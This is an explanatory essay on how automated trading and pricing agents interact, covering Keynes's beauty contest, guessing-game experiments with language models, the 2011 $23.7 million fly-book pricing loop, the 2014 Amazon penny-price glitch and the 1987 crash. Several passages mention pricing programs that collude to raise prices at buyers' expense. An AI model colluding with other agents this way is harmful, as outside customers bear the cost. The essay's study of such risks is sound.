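# When software agents respond to each other instead of the people they act for: market failures from 1987 to the age of AI agents

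## Agents, the people they act for, and the other agents they respond to

Software agents are programs that buy, sell, set prices or bargain for someone else. Some are tiny, such as a shop's script that prices every item one percent below the cheapest rival. Others are language models that follow a paragraph of instructions to haggle over a used car. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, a term from economics and law for anyone who hands a task to another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" in the same sense but tends to reserve "agent" for more autonomous, goal-directed systems. The wider sense works better for markets, since some of the best-known failures involve programs of a line or two.

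An agent can respond to other agents in two ways. It can follow a reaction rule, a fixed rule (such as the shop's script) that sets its next action based on what others have just done. Or it can use opponent modelling, which means predicting what other agents will do and acting on the prediction. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the many methods for making these predictions, which may also cover other agents' goals and beliefs. Either way, the agent's behaviour depends on other software, and the result can differ from what its principal wanted or what the market needs.

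### Why rivals get more attention than the principal

Unlike a program that runs a boiler, a program that sells books has to consider its competitors, because whether $20 is a good price depends on whether the next seller asks $19 or $40. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses poker to show how complicated this can get. Without betting, a player would need to know only the odds of the cards. But each bet reveals something about a hidden hand, and because players know this, some bluff. A good player therefore has to model the other players too, and there are far too many possible lines of play for that model to be more than approximate. Manheim adds that many systems leave opponents out and treat their behaviour as noise.

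The principal, meanwhile, usually gives instructions only once. Economists call an agreement that fixes what the agent should do in every possible state of the world a "complete contract". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people normally can't write one for either an employee or a program. Spelling out every contingency is impossible or too expensive, some of the relevant information arrives only later, and engineers can't always build the reward they would like the system to pursue. On this view, instructions normally fall short of what the principal wants, and careful drafting only narrows the gap. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument for language models and adds that human values are hard to translate into a number to maximise. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote an example of an instruction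 people may soon give: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It leaves out almost everything else the principal might care about, from the choice of suppliers to the treatment of customers.

The agent has one incomplete message from its principal and a constant stream of moves from its rivals, and its score (profit, units sold, auctions won) depends on those moves. Anything the principal left out of the score has no further influence on what the agent does. This is harmless as long as the score matches what the principal wants, and watching rivals closely then serves the principal well. Problems start when rivals' moves lead the agent into situations the principal didn't foresee. For example, pricing "one percent below the cheapest rival" is sensible at ordinary prices, but if two shops follow this rule, both end up selling below cost unless someone has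 set a minimum price.

Incomplete instructions can also distort prices for everyone. Hadfield and Koh point out that a shopping agent that slightly misunderstands its principal will buy slightly the wrong goods, a minor harm that falls only on that principal. But if many such agents err in the same direction, market prices stop reflecting what people want. The errors cancel out if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. Of these conditions, independence seems doubtful because a few similar underlying models are likely to power many agents, as Hammond and colleagues note.

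### Keynes's beauty contest

People worried that traders watch each other more than the thing they trade long before trading software existed. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A sensible entrant therefore ignores personal taste and picks the faces that others will pick. Because the others are doing the same, the entrant must guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree and thought that some people practised the fourth and fifth.

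Keynes also gave the example of an investor who thinks a share's long-run earnings justify a price of 30. The share costs 25 today, but the investor expects the market to price it at 20 in three months, so it makes no sense to pay 25 now. Even an owner who means to keep the share for good would do better to wait and pay 20. Attention to the crowd serves the principal in this example, but the price no longer reflects the share's long-run earnings. Keynes worried that a country's real investment follows such prices.

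Keynes granted that some investors patiently ignore the game, and that a market where they predominate is very different. But he argued that it is difficult to get rich this way, because long-term forecasting is harder than guessing the crowd's next move, and a patient investor needs larger reserves and can borrow less. He added that the principals, the committees and boards that employ investment managers, are toughest on managers who depart from average opinion, so managers learn to stay close to it. A firm that judges its trading program on each month's returns probably pushes the program toward average opinion in much the same way.

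### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A number game shows the levels of reasoning more exactly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

- At level 0 a player doesn't think about the others and picks at random. Many such players average 50.
- At level 1 a player expects the others to be at level 0 and answers two-thirds of 50, about 33.
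- At level 2 a player expects level 1 from the others and answers two-thirds of 33, about 22.

A level-*n* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* increases. Zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only guess that nobody would want to change if everybody made it.

Zero is also a bad guess against real people. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 German marks a round. The average guess in the first round was 36.7, which made the best answer about 25, close to level 2. Nobody chose zero, which would have lost. The economist Richard Thaler describes two runs with newspaper readers in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* (2015). The average guess was 18.9 in 1997 and 17.3 in 2015, so the winning guesses were 13 and 12.

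The rules were the same each time, but the best answer moved from 25 to 12 because the players were different. The number represents nothing outside the game, so there is no true figure to discover, and someone who predicts the others perfectly wins every round but learns only what the others will do. Keynes's own version, where the target is the average itself, constrains the answer even less, since (as Nagel notes) any number is an equilibrium if everybody picks it. The game shows that a forecast can be excellent and profitable without containing any information about value. It doesn't show that market forecasts contain no such information, because real shares pay dividends, which presumably pulls prices back towards value in the end.

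Language models show the same dependence on the opponent. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models, 50 times for each type of opponent. In 21 of them, the typical guess fell from 20 when the prompt said the opponents were humans to 0 when it said they were other AI models. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, either gave the same answer throughout or showed no consistent pattern. Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but the result doesn't seem to require that explanation, since the models had very likely encountered this well-known game in their training text and the prompt told them whom they were playing. For markets, the important finding is that most of the models changed their answers depending on who else was playing, even though the question and rules stayed the same.

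### Reacting without predicting

In the later rounds of Nagel's game, reacting and predicting lead to different guesses. Players saw the average after each round. Suppose it was 36.7. A player who reacts assumes the others will repeat their guesses, takes two-thirds of the average and guesses 24.5. Nagel compares this to the firms in Cournot's theory, each of which replies to its rivals' last move. A player who predicts expects the others to guess 24.5, and so guesses two-thirds of that, 16.3. By the fourth round, only about 10 percent of guesses were near the reactive answer, while 48 percent were near the predictive one. Even so, Nagel found no sign that people reasoned more deeply as the rounds went by, and thought a simple habit of adjusting in the direction suggested by the last mistake explained the later rounds better.

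A program with a reaction rule has no expectations about its rivals that could turn out to be wrong. The person who wrote the rule may have assumed that rivals would not change their behaviour, but often made no such assumption. Opponent modelling needs an estimate of the other player and, ideally, some way to revise it. Language models may not revise their estimates well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that a model picks one level of reasoning based on the type of game and keeps it in every round, whereas people would adjust. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests the ability to use an estimate separately from the ability to form one, by describing the opponent's depth of reasoning to the model in one condition and supplying only a record of past moves in the other. Programs that learn by trial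 and error fall between reaction rules and opponent modelling, because whatever they learn about rivals is only implicit in their estimates of how well each action works.

In several of the famous cases, the programs made no predictions. Manheim describes the software behind the $23.7 million book as a pair of deterministic linear pricing bots. The portfolio insurance programs of 1987 sold because prices had fallen, regardless of what anyone else was about to do.

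### Loop gain

The strength of the feedback between agents matters in such cases. Hammond and colleagues describe a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Whether the cycle dampens or amplifies a change depends on the loop gain, which is the factor by which the change has been multiplied when it returns to its source after passing once through all the reacting agents.

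Suppose seller A's program passes on half of any change in seller B's price, and B's program changes its price by 1.6 times any change in A's. A raises its price by $10 for some outside reason. B then goes up by $16, and A goes up by another $8. The loop gain is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so each of A's increases is 0.8 times the one before. The next two are $6.40 and $5.12, and they continue to shrink toward zero. A's price ends $50 higher, five times the original increase. If A instead passes on three-quarters of B's changes, the loop gain is 1.2 and the increases grow. A's second increase is $12, its third is $14.40, and the tenth trip round the loop adds about $62. The increases continue until a limit is reached, a person steps in or someone runs out of money.

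Neither seller can work out the loop gain from its own program alone, because the gain is a product of both sellers' rules. Seller B used the same rule in the harmless case and the explosive one. Prediction can also change the gain. A trader who expects others to sell may raise it by selling first, while one who expects a rebound may lower it by buying.

### Who loses

People often run together three different outcomes under the heading of algorithms gone wrong.

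- **Own-principal loss**: the agent's own principal does worse than intended. A bidding program with orders to win an auction pays more than its owner can ever resell the item for.
- **Shared loss**: every principal does worse, though each agent does what its principal set it to do. Ten funds' programs all sell because the price is falling, and all ten get a worse price than if they had waited.
- **Outsiders' loss**: the principals gain and third parties pay. Two petrol stations' programs stop undercutting each other, and drivers pay more.

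The remedy depends on who bears the loss. A principal who is losing money because of its own agent has a strong reason to rewrite the agent's instructions and can do so immediately. When principals share a loss, none of them can fix it alone, because a fund that holds back while the other nine sell may end up selling last, at the lowest price. When outsiders bear the loss, the principals could stop it but don't want to.

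Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. They call a failure miscoordination if cooperation is desirable and the agents have the same objective. In one of their experiments, two language models tuned on different countries' driving rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. They call a failure conflict if cooperation is desirable but the agents' objectives only partly overlap. Conflict covers any outcome where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as cooperation between competing sellers.

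Collusion corresponds closely to outsiders' loss. Most shared losses in markets would count as conflict, because traders seldom have identical objectives. Own-principal loss has no category of its own, because Hammond and colleagues set aside the alignment of single systems as a problem that can arise with only one agent present. This leaves a gap for markets, where an agent can serve its principal well until it meets a particular rival. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) covers this better. It separates failures of control, where an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. But it measures both by the welfare of the principals, so it doesn't count losses to a buyer who has no agent in the game.

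Sorting by objectives is also awkward when the agents barely have any. It is hard to say whether two one-line pricing rules share an objective, though it is usually possible to find out who lost money. Hammond and colleagues mention the $23.7 million book in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, and they list the Flash Crash of May 2010 only under contributing risk factors, not under any of their three failure modes.

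## Two booksellers' pricing programs and the $23.7 million book, 2011

On 18 April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. None of the reports from the time records a sale, though people often say that the book sold for that sum. The price came from two sellers' programs, each of which repeatedly set its own price at a fixed multiple of the other's.

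### What Eisen saw

Nearly all the evidence comes from *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), a blog post by Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley. A postdoc in Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of the book, which was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, priced at $1,730,045.91 by a seller called profnath and $2,198,177.95 by a seller called bordeebook. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* also gives bordeebook's price. Eisen first suspected a joke by a graduate student, but both sellers were substantial businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the past year.

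The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from about $468,000 to less than $5,000. By the end of that day bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57. Eisen noticed that this was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day, so at least one seller had to be calculating its price from the other's. He kept watching and found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. This cycle continued for another week.

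Neither seller ever confirmed these rules, and neither they nor Amazon answered CNN's questions for *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). Still, the evidence for the rules is about as strong as prices alone can provide. Adam Goucher, a member of the math-fun mailing list (*Algorithmic traders gone wild*), found that the two ratios varied by only about one part in a million. The pattern also held at the end of the episode, on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

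### The arithmetic of the climb

Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. At one round a day, a price doubles in about 2.9 days. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.78, which raises bordeebook's first observed price of $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23.7 million. CNN reports that Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, a span of ten days, which is consistent with ten daily rounds.

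If bordeebook's price started near the $134.97 of the later reset, it needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, which suggests that nobody had checked it for roughly six weeks. A different starting price changes the estimate only modestly, to about 46 rounds from $35 or 32 from $1,000.

The assumption of one round a day is less certain, because prices after the reset didn't fit it. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, when four daily rounds from $134.97 would have produced $349. CNN found it at $976.98 two days later, when six rounds would have produced $562. Adweek reported that this was bordeebook's price and that profnath no longer had the book in stock. Some of the second rise therefore probably had a different cause, and six weeks is only a rough estimate for the first rise.

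### When two multiplying rules climb, fall or stop

Suppose seller A always charges *a* times B's price, and seller B always charges *b* times A's. After each has changed its price once, both prices are *ab* times what they were. Prices therefore climb without limit if *ab*, the loop gain, is above one, fall towards zero if it is below one, and stay where they are if it is one.

| A's rule | B's rule | Product | $20 after 10 rounds | $20 after 50 rounds |
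|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% below B | 1% below A | 0.9801 | $16.36 | $7.32 |
| 1% below B | 1% above A | 0.9999 | $19.98 | $19.90 |
| 1% below B | 5% above A | 1.0395 | $29.46 | $138.76 |
| 0.17% below B (profnath) | 27.0589% above A (bordeebook) | 1.2684 | $215.62 | about $2.9 million |

Profnath undercut the other seller by so little that any markup above about 0.17 percent would have raised prices. Profnath would have had to undercut by 21 percent to offset a 27 percent markup.

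A price limit in either program is enough to stop both prices from rising or falling further. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66. In the falling case, where each seller charges 1 percent less than the other, a floor of $12 in A's program leaves A at $12 and B at $11.88. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software to Amazon sellers, told CNN that leaving out such limits was "a very basic mistake".

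Bordeebook wasn't trying to undercut anyone, so CNN's description of the episode as a robot price war is misleading. When two programs are set to undercut each other, the product of their price multipliers is below one, and their prices fall. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, Gregory (2011), a rare-book dealer who prices by hand, thought this happened to most used books. Many end up at a penny, and the seller makes money from the shipping charge. Book Riot likewise traces penny books to sellers whose software is set to make their listing the cheapest on Amazon, whatever the price.

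### Why each rule made sense alone

Profnath's rule fits a seller who wants to offer the cheapest new copy but sees no reason to undercut the competition by more than a few cents. If the competing copy is $10, the rule sets a price of $9.98.

Bordeebook's rule set its price above profnath's, even though buyers could see both copies on the same page. Eisen's preferred explanation, which is a guess, was that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had copied someone else's listing and would buy that copy if an order came in. If profnath charged $100, bordeebook would charge $127.06, buy the book from profnath and keep the difference, less shipping and fees. A reseller like this has to price above its supplier and raise its price whenever the supplier does. Eisen also considered whether some buyers would pay extra for a seller with a much longer record of good ratings, and Gregory says that some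 booksellers overprice to suggest a better copy or a better class of shop.

There is some support for the guess. GOOD's *What do you call a thriving marketplace of robots buying nonexistent books* describes resellers on Amazon offering "used" copies of a print-on-demand title that probably had no used copies. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reports that a week after the reset, bordeebook was offering a used copy for $956.98, while another seller wanted $197.67 for one in better condition. This is only weak evidence against the guess, since Eisen suspected bordeebook of listing a book it didn't have. If Eisen was right, only one of the new copies listed on the page existed, and its price was based on a marked-up version of that same price.

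### Who lost

The episode harmed hardly anybody. Used copies stayed on sale from $35.54 throughout, so a scientist who needed the text could get it for an ordinary price. Someone who insisted on a new copy couldn't get one at a reasonable price for some weeks. Profnath couldn't sell its book, and bordeebook lost any chance it had of reselling a copy at a profit. Going by the prices after the reset, these losses probably came to about a hundred dollars. Gawker's headline is wrong in two ways, since the sellers set the price and there is no sign that anyone was charged it.

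This shared loss was unusual because either seller could end it alone, and profnath's one price change did so within a day. The high prices also didn't benefit the sellers, whereas later studies describe pricing programs that raise prices profitably. The episode is good evidence that two rules that are harmless separately can produce an absurd result together, but it gives little reason to think such results do much damage.

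Absurd book prices continued after 2011. In a 2018 story, carried by WRAL as *Amazon’s Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback*, the New York Times found a scholarly hardcover listed at $3,204, more than 32 times the going price. Amazon said the examples it was shown were errors and removed them. Such prices can come from a pricing loop, a typing mistake or a hopeful seller, and a single listing isn't enough to tell which.

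### The penny prices of December 2014

Prices that are far too low do more harm than prices that are far too high, because people buy at them. On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, goods on Amazon's UK marketplace went on sale for as little as a penny. The sellers used software from RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, to adjust their prices and keep them competitive. A rival firm, Feedvisor, told Business Insider (*Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*, 2014) that the fault affected around 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items.

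Some writers blamed a downward version of the loop in the fly-book case. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described "a self-reinforcing loop" but gave no source. In *What can be learnt from Amazon’s website price glitch*, thinkTRIBE guessed that two shops, each trying to be cheapest, might have undercut each other down to 1p, but admitted not knowing the root cause.

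A fault in the one program is much more likely. RepricerExpress told clients in an email that evening that the problem was "an issue with our software", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, told EcommerceBytes (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*) that the problem had caused the tool to send incorrect prices to Amazon. The tool was also supposed never to go below the minimum price each seller had set, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that this safeguard failed. Ordinary undercutting would have stopped at those minimums.

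The timing also doesn't fit a price war. Two sellers who undercut each other by 1 percent need about 378 rounds to get from £20 to a penny. To do that in an hour, they would need a round about every ten seconds. The Irish Times (*Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*) reported that the tool could process 60,000 listings an hour. Even if each seller had that capacity to itself, the tool could have repriced a shop's 1,000 listings only 60 times in that hour. Other companies' programs may have followed some of the penny prices down, though none of the reports mentions it. The reports also don't explain what broke inside the tool, which RepricerExpress was still investigating.

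Sellers' losses depended heavily on who shipped the goods. Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel them, but those who kept stock in Amazon's warehouses often couldn't, because the warehouses shipped it automatically. The video games shop Go2Games told Channel 4 News that £10,990.78 of its goods had gone out to customers who paid £146.59. City AM's *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* reports its director's estimate that £358,000 of stock was affected, so the shop lost about 3 percent of what it might have. Another merchant told EcommerceBytes that it had lost £100,000 of inventory in two hours and expected to go bankrupt. These are the sellers' own figures, given while many cancellations were still under way. Amazon said that it had cancelled the vast majority of orders.

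Cancelling orders also hurt sellers. Stuart Cameron, who ran two cosmetics shops, told City AM that Amazon's score for the business had fallen from excellent to poor within hours and that it would lose orders for months as a result. Amazon told sellers to ask the software company about compensation. According to a Guardian article that Manchester Digital reprinted (*Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*), the software company had offered none by the following Monday, and some sellers had hired lawyers.

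This was a simple case of own-principal loss, and it didn't require a second agent. It did far more damage in an hour than the fly-book programs did in weeks, because a $23 million asking price only prevents a sale, while a seller who asks a penny may sell their entire stock the same day.

### Floors and ceilings now

Pricing tools reflect this difference. Amazon's free tool, *Automate pricing*, requires sellers to set a minimum price, but a maximum is optional. If a seller sets no maximum, Amazon promises to keep the price from going "significantly higher than recent prices". The tool still allows rules that price above or below a rival, so a seller could write something close to either fly-book rule today. The check on recent prices would probably catch a rise of 27 percent a day, but it might miss a slow climb, because the recent prices would be climbing too. Amazon advises sellers to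 set a maximum. Another tool, SellerLogic (*Min price & Max price*), doesn't start repricing until the seller has set both limits.

Amazon also has its own price limits, which apply whichever tool a seller uses. Repricer.com's *Potential pricing errors* explains that Amazon takes a listing down if its price is outside the minimum and maximum entered in the seller's Amazon account, and applies its own judgement if the seller has entered none. Changing the tool's limits doesn't change Amazon's, or the reverse. Repricer.com's *Minimum and maximum prices* calls Amazon's limits the "final safety net". Sellers could once opt out of these checks, but in the same week as the penny prices, Amazon told its UK sellers that it would end the opt-out on 14 January 2015.

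On the day the change took effect, SellerEngine's *Prevent Amazon from delisting your items* (2015) told sellers with long inventories that they could avoid delisting by uploading a minimum price of $0.01 and a very high maximum. Those limits would not have protected a seller against a repeat of December.

A sensible minimum price can also fail if the data behind it are wrong. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's seller forum, a merchant reports selling £6 items for 67p. The merchant attributes this to a false shipping charge that Amazon's data feed had added and the repricing tool subtracted from the item's price. In a second thread about the same night's orders, a seller reports that Amazon does take such listings down if the minimum is entered in Amazon itself.

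A more common problem is a floor that works but is set too low. Repricer.com's *Why Your Amazon Repricing Keeps Lowering Your Price to the Bottom* (2026) describes two programs, each set to beat the lowest price by a cent, driving each other to their floors within minutes. A seller who sets a floor of $14.00 but breaks even at $15.50 loses $1.50 on every sale at that floor. Rivals can provoke this deliberately. According to a reader's comment on ChannelX (2014), a seller without repricing software told a radio programme about cutting prices to make the programs lower theirs, waiting for their owners to sell out, and then raising prices again.

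Repricer.com recommends that sellers match the price in the "Buy Box", the offer that Amazon features on the product page, instead of undercutting it. The company says this breaks the loop immediately, which seems too strong. If the rival's program still undercuts and its lower price wins the Buy Box, the first seller matches that price, the rival goes a cent lower, and the price keeps falling at half the speed. Matching works if both sellers do it, or if the rival's program doesn't undercut an equal price.

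The company also sells a feature called *Sleep mode*, which can reset a seller's prices to their maximum for an hour or so each night in the hope that competitors' programs will raise theirs too. If they do, price-cutting restarts from a higher level, the sellers recover their margins, and buyers pay more.

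## Portfolio insurance and the stock market crash of October 1987

Falling prices can trigger more selling on a stock exchange, much as they trigger more undercutting on Amazon. Many people believe that computer programs drove the American stock market down in this way in October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 31 percent between the close on Tuesday 13 October and the close on Monday 19 October. On the Monday alone it fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of 1929.

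To explain the crash, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman. The commission's report (1988) put much of the blame on a few institutions whose computer models required them to sell as prices fell. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the US futures markets, had similar trading records, but its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) found no support for the idea that these sales had produced a downward spiral.

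### Three meanings of "program trading"

Much of the public blame fell on "program trading", a name that covers three different activities.

Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling shares or index futures as prices fall, to keep a fund's value above a set minimum. Index futures are contracts that gain or lose value with a share index such as the S&P 500, so a fund can protect itself by selling them instead of its shares.

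In index arbitrage, a trader compares the prices of index futures and the underlying shares, buys whichever is relatively cheap and sells the other. Futures normally cost slightly more than the shares because the buyer can earn interest on the cash until the contract settles, and this interest usually exceeds the dividends the buyer gives up. If heavy selling pushes futures well below that level, an arbitrageur buys futures, sells the matching shares and keeps the difference, whichever way the market moves next. Arbitrageurs respond to the gap between the two prices, and the trades that close it transfer selling from one market to the other.

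The New York Stock Exchange defined a program trade as any order worth at least $1 million that covered 15 or more different shares. Brokers could send such baskets to the trading floor through a computer system called DOT. The economist Peter Fortune pointed out in a 1993 review of the crash for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that this definition doesn't require a computer to have made the decision. It includes a basket of shares that a manager personally decides to sell and sends through DOT, but not a portfolio insurer's sale of futures in Chicago.

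Portfolio insurance was less automatic than its reputation suggests. According to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), insurers ran their models only periodically, because the work took time and each trade cost money, and then sold in batches. On 19 October, several people refused to follow the models.

### What the pension funds wanted

Pension funds wanted to profit when shares rose without bearing the whole loss when they fell. A fund can get this by buying a put option, which gives it the right to sell at a fixed price, but the option costs money up front. Portfolio insurance tries to produce a similar result by buying shares as prices rise and selling them as prices fall. Specialist firms ran the models for the funds. These firms mostly traded futures, which were cheaper and quicker to sell than shares, and several had no authority to trade their clients'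 shares.

By October 1987 these programs covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. The Task Force found that funds with insurance typically put more of their money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Each fund's plan depended on liquidity, the amount it could sell quickly without moving the price much. The market had enough liquidity for any one fund to sell, but not for all of them to sell on the same day.

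### A fund that follows the rule

The constant-proportion rule is one of the simplest forms of portfolio insurance. The fund sets a floor, and always holds shares worth a fixed multiple of its excess over that floor. With a multiple of three:

shares held = 3 × (value of the fund − floor)

Suppose a fund worth 100 has a floor of 80 and keeps three times its excess over the floor in shares. The excess is 20, so the fund holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall 10 percent, the shares lose 6 and the fund is worth 94. The excess is now 14, so the fund should hold 42 in shares. It holds 54, so it must sell 12.

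| | Value of fund | Excess over 80 | Shares it should hold | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 60 | – |
| After a 10% fall | 94 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| After another 10% fall | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

Under the same rule, a 10 percent rise from the start would make the fund buy 12. The floor holds only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If prices dropped by more than a third before the fund could trade, it would lose more than 20 on its original 60 and end up below the floor.

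This example assumes that the fund's own sales don't affect the price. Suppose instead that whenever prices fall, the resulting sales bring a further fall of *g* times the size. A first shock of *s* percent then causes a fall of *gs*, which causes another of *g*²*s*, and so on. If *g* is below one, the total is

total fall = *s* / (1 − *g*)

Here *g* is the loop gain. An 8 percent shock grows to 10 percent with a gain of 0.2, to 16 percent with a gain of 0.5, and to 40 percent with a gain of 0.8.

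Judging by the amounts of money involved, the gain should have been tiny. The Task Force estimated that a 10 percent fall would require sales of at least $12 billion. That was less than 0.4 percent of the total value of US shares, which was roughly $3.2 trillion. If selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent, *g* is about 0.04, and a 10 percent shock grows only to 10.4 percent. For the programs to double that shock, selling less than 0.4 percent of the market would have to lower prices by 5 percent. The case against portfolio insurance therefore depends on the market having been far more sensitive to selling than it appeared.

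### Wednesday to Friday, 14–16 October

The Task Force traced the first fall to two pieces of news on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than the markets had expected. The dollar fell, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made shares less attractive. The same morning, members of a House committee filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and traders who had bought likely takeover targets began to sell.

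By midday, portfolio insurers were selling futures heavily. In the hour from 12:15, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold $300 million of shares, almost a quarter of the exchange's volume, and the Dow fell 45 points. It ended the day down 95 points, then a record. It lost another 57 on Thursday. On Friday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $2.1 billion of shares, and the Dow fell 108 points, a new record.

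Even so, the insurers had sold far less than their models required. By Friday's close the market was down about 10 percent, which called for sales of at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion, leaving more than $8 billion still to sell. By comparison, all the shares traded on the exchange on Monday, the busiest day in its history, came to about $21 billion. One fund had followed its adviser's instructions exactly all week. Over the weekend, the adviser told it to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

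### Traders who sold ahead of the programs

Other people could predict these sales. On 12 October, as Carlson notes, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Trading firms understood roughly how the rule worked and could see that the insurers had not yet sold as much as it required. The Task Force concluded that a number of these firms sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers had to sell.

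Here, people were modelling an opponent that followed a reaction rule. This took little skill, because anyone who knew the rule and the latest prices could work out whether the insurers would buy or sell next. Selling ahead of the insurers also raises the loop gain. A later section discusses AI traders that exploit mechanical ones in simulated markets.

These traders' contribution is harder to judge. On Friday they sold $1.4 billion of shares as a group and bought $1.1 billion, so their net sales were small compared with the insurers' futures sales that day. Trading records also can't show why anyone sold. Mutual funds still had shares to sell too, because on Friday alone customers of a few fund groups withdrew $750 million more than those funds had raised by selling shares.

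### Monday 19 October

Before New York opened, shares had fallen 2.5 percent in Tokyo and, by midday there, 10 percent in London. When trading began in New York, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many large companies' shares didn't start trading for an hour. The published index kept using Friday's closing prices for these shares, so futures, which opened on time and much lower, appeared to be at a record discount to it.

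Arbitrageurs reacted to this discount by placing orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get, intending to buy futures afterwards. But the shares opened far lower than the index had implied, which meant that the discount had barely existed and the expected profit was gone. At about 10:50 the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Futures prices jumped, and shares began a rally that lasted about an hour.

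Between 11:40 am and 2 pm, portfolio insurers sold another $1.3 billion of futures and about $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One client sold 13 baskets of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before stopping around 2 pm.

By then DOT was so far behind that arbitrageurs couldn't tell what price they would get for their shares, so many stopped trading. This removed their selling from the stock market, but also their buying from the futures market. Futures dropped to 20 points below the index. The Task Force thought this discount frightened off people who might otherwise have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738.

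A handful of institutions did much of the selling. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion in shares, and three sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion. All portfolio insurers together sold about $4 billion in futures. The Task Force called those sales a small fraction of what the insurers' models required.

### Tuesday's halt in futures trading

On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and the Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. The exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account, so arbitrage was still not keeping futures prices in line with stock prices. Portfolio insurers kept selling futures, which fell 27 percent between 10 am and 12:15. At their lowest, futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700.

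The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in futures, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed soon after 1 pm, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. It looks as if sales of futures had been holding share prices down. But companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares, which the CFTC mentions as one reason for the midday rise, so we can't tell how much of the rise the halt caused. The Task Force nevertheless recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount.

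### The CFTC's case against the cascade

The CFTC staff tested the cascade theory, according to which bad news lowers share prices, portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell shares, share prices fall again, and the insurers sell more. The staff collected records from 16 firms, including 12 brokers and three investment managers that used portfolio insurance, and sorted the trades by half-hour.

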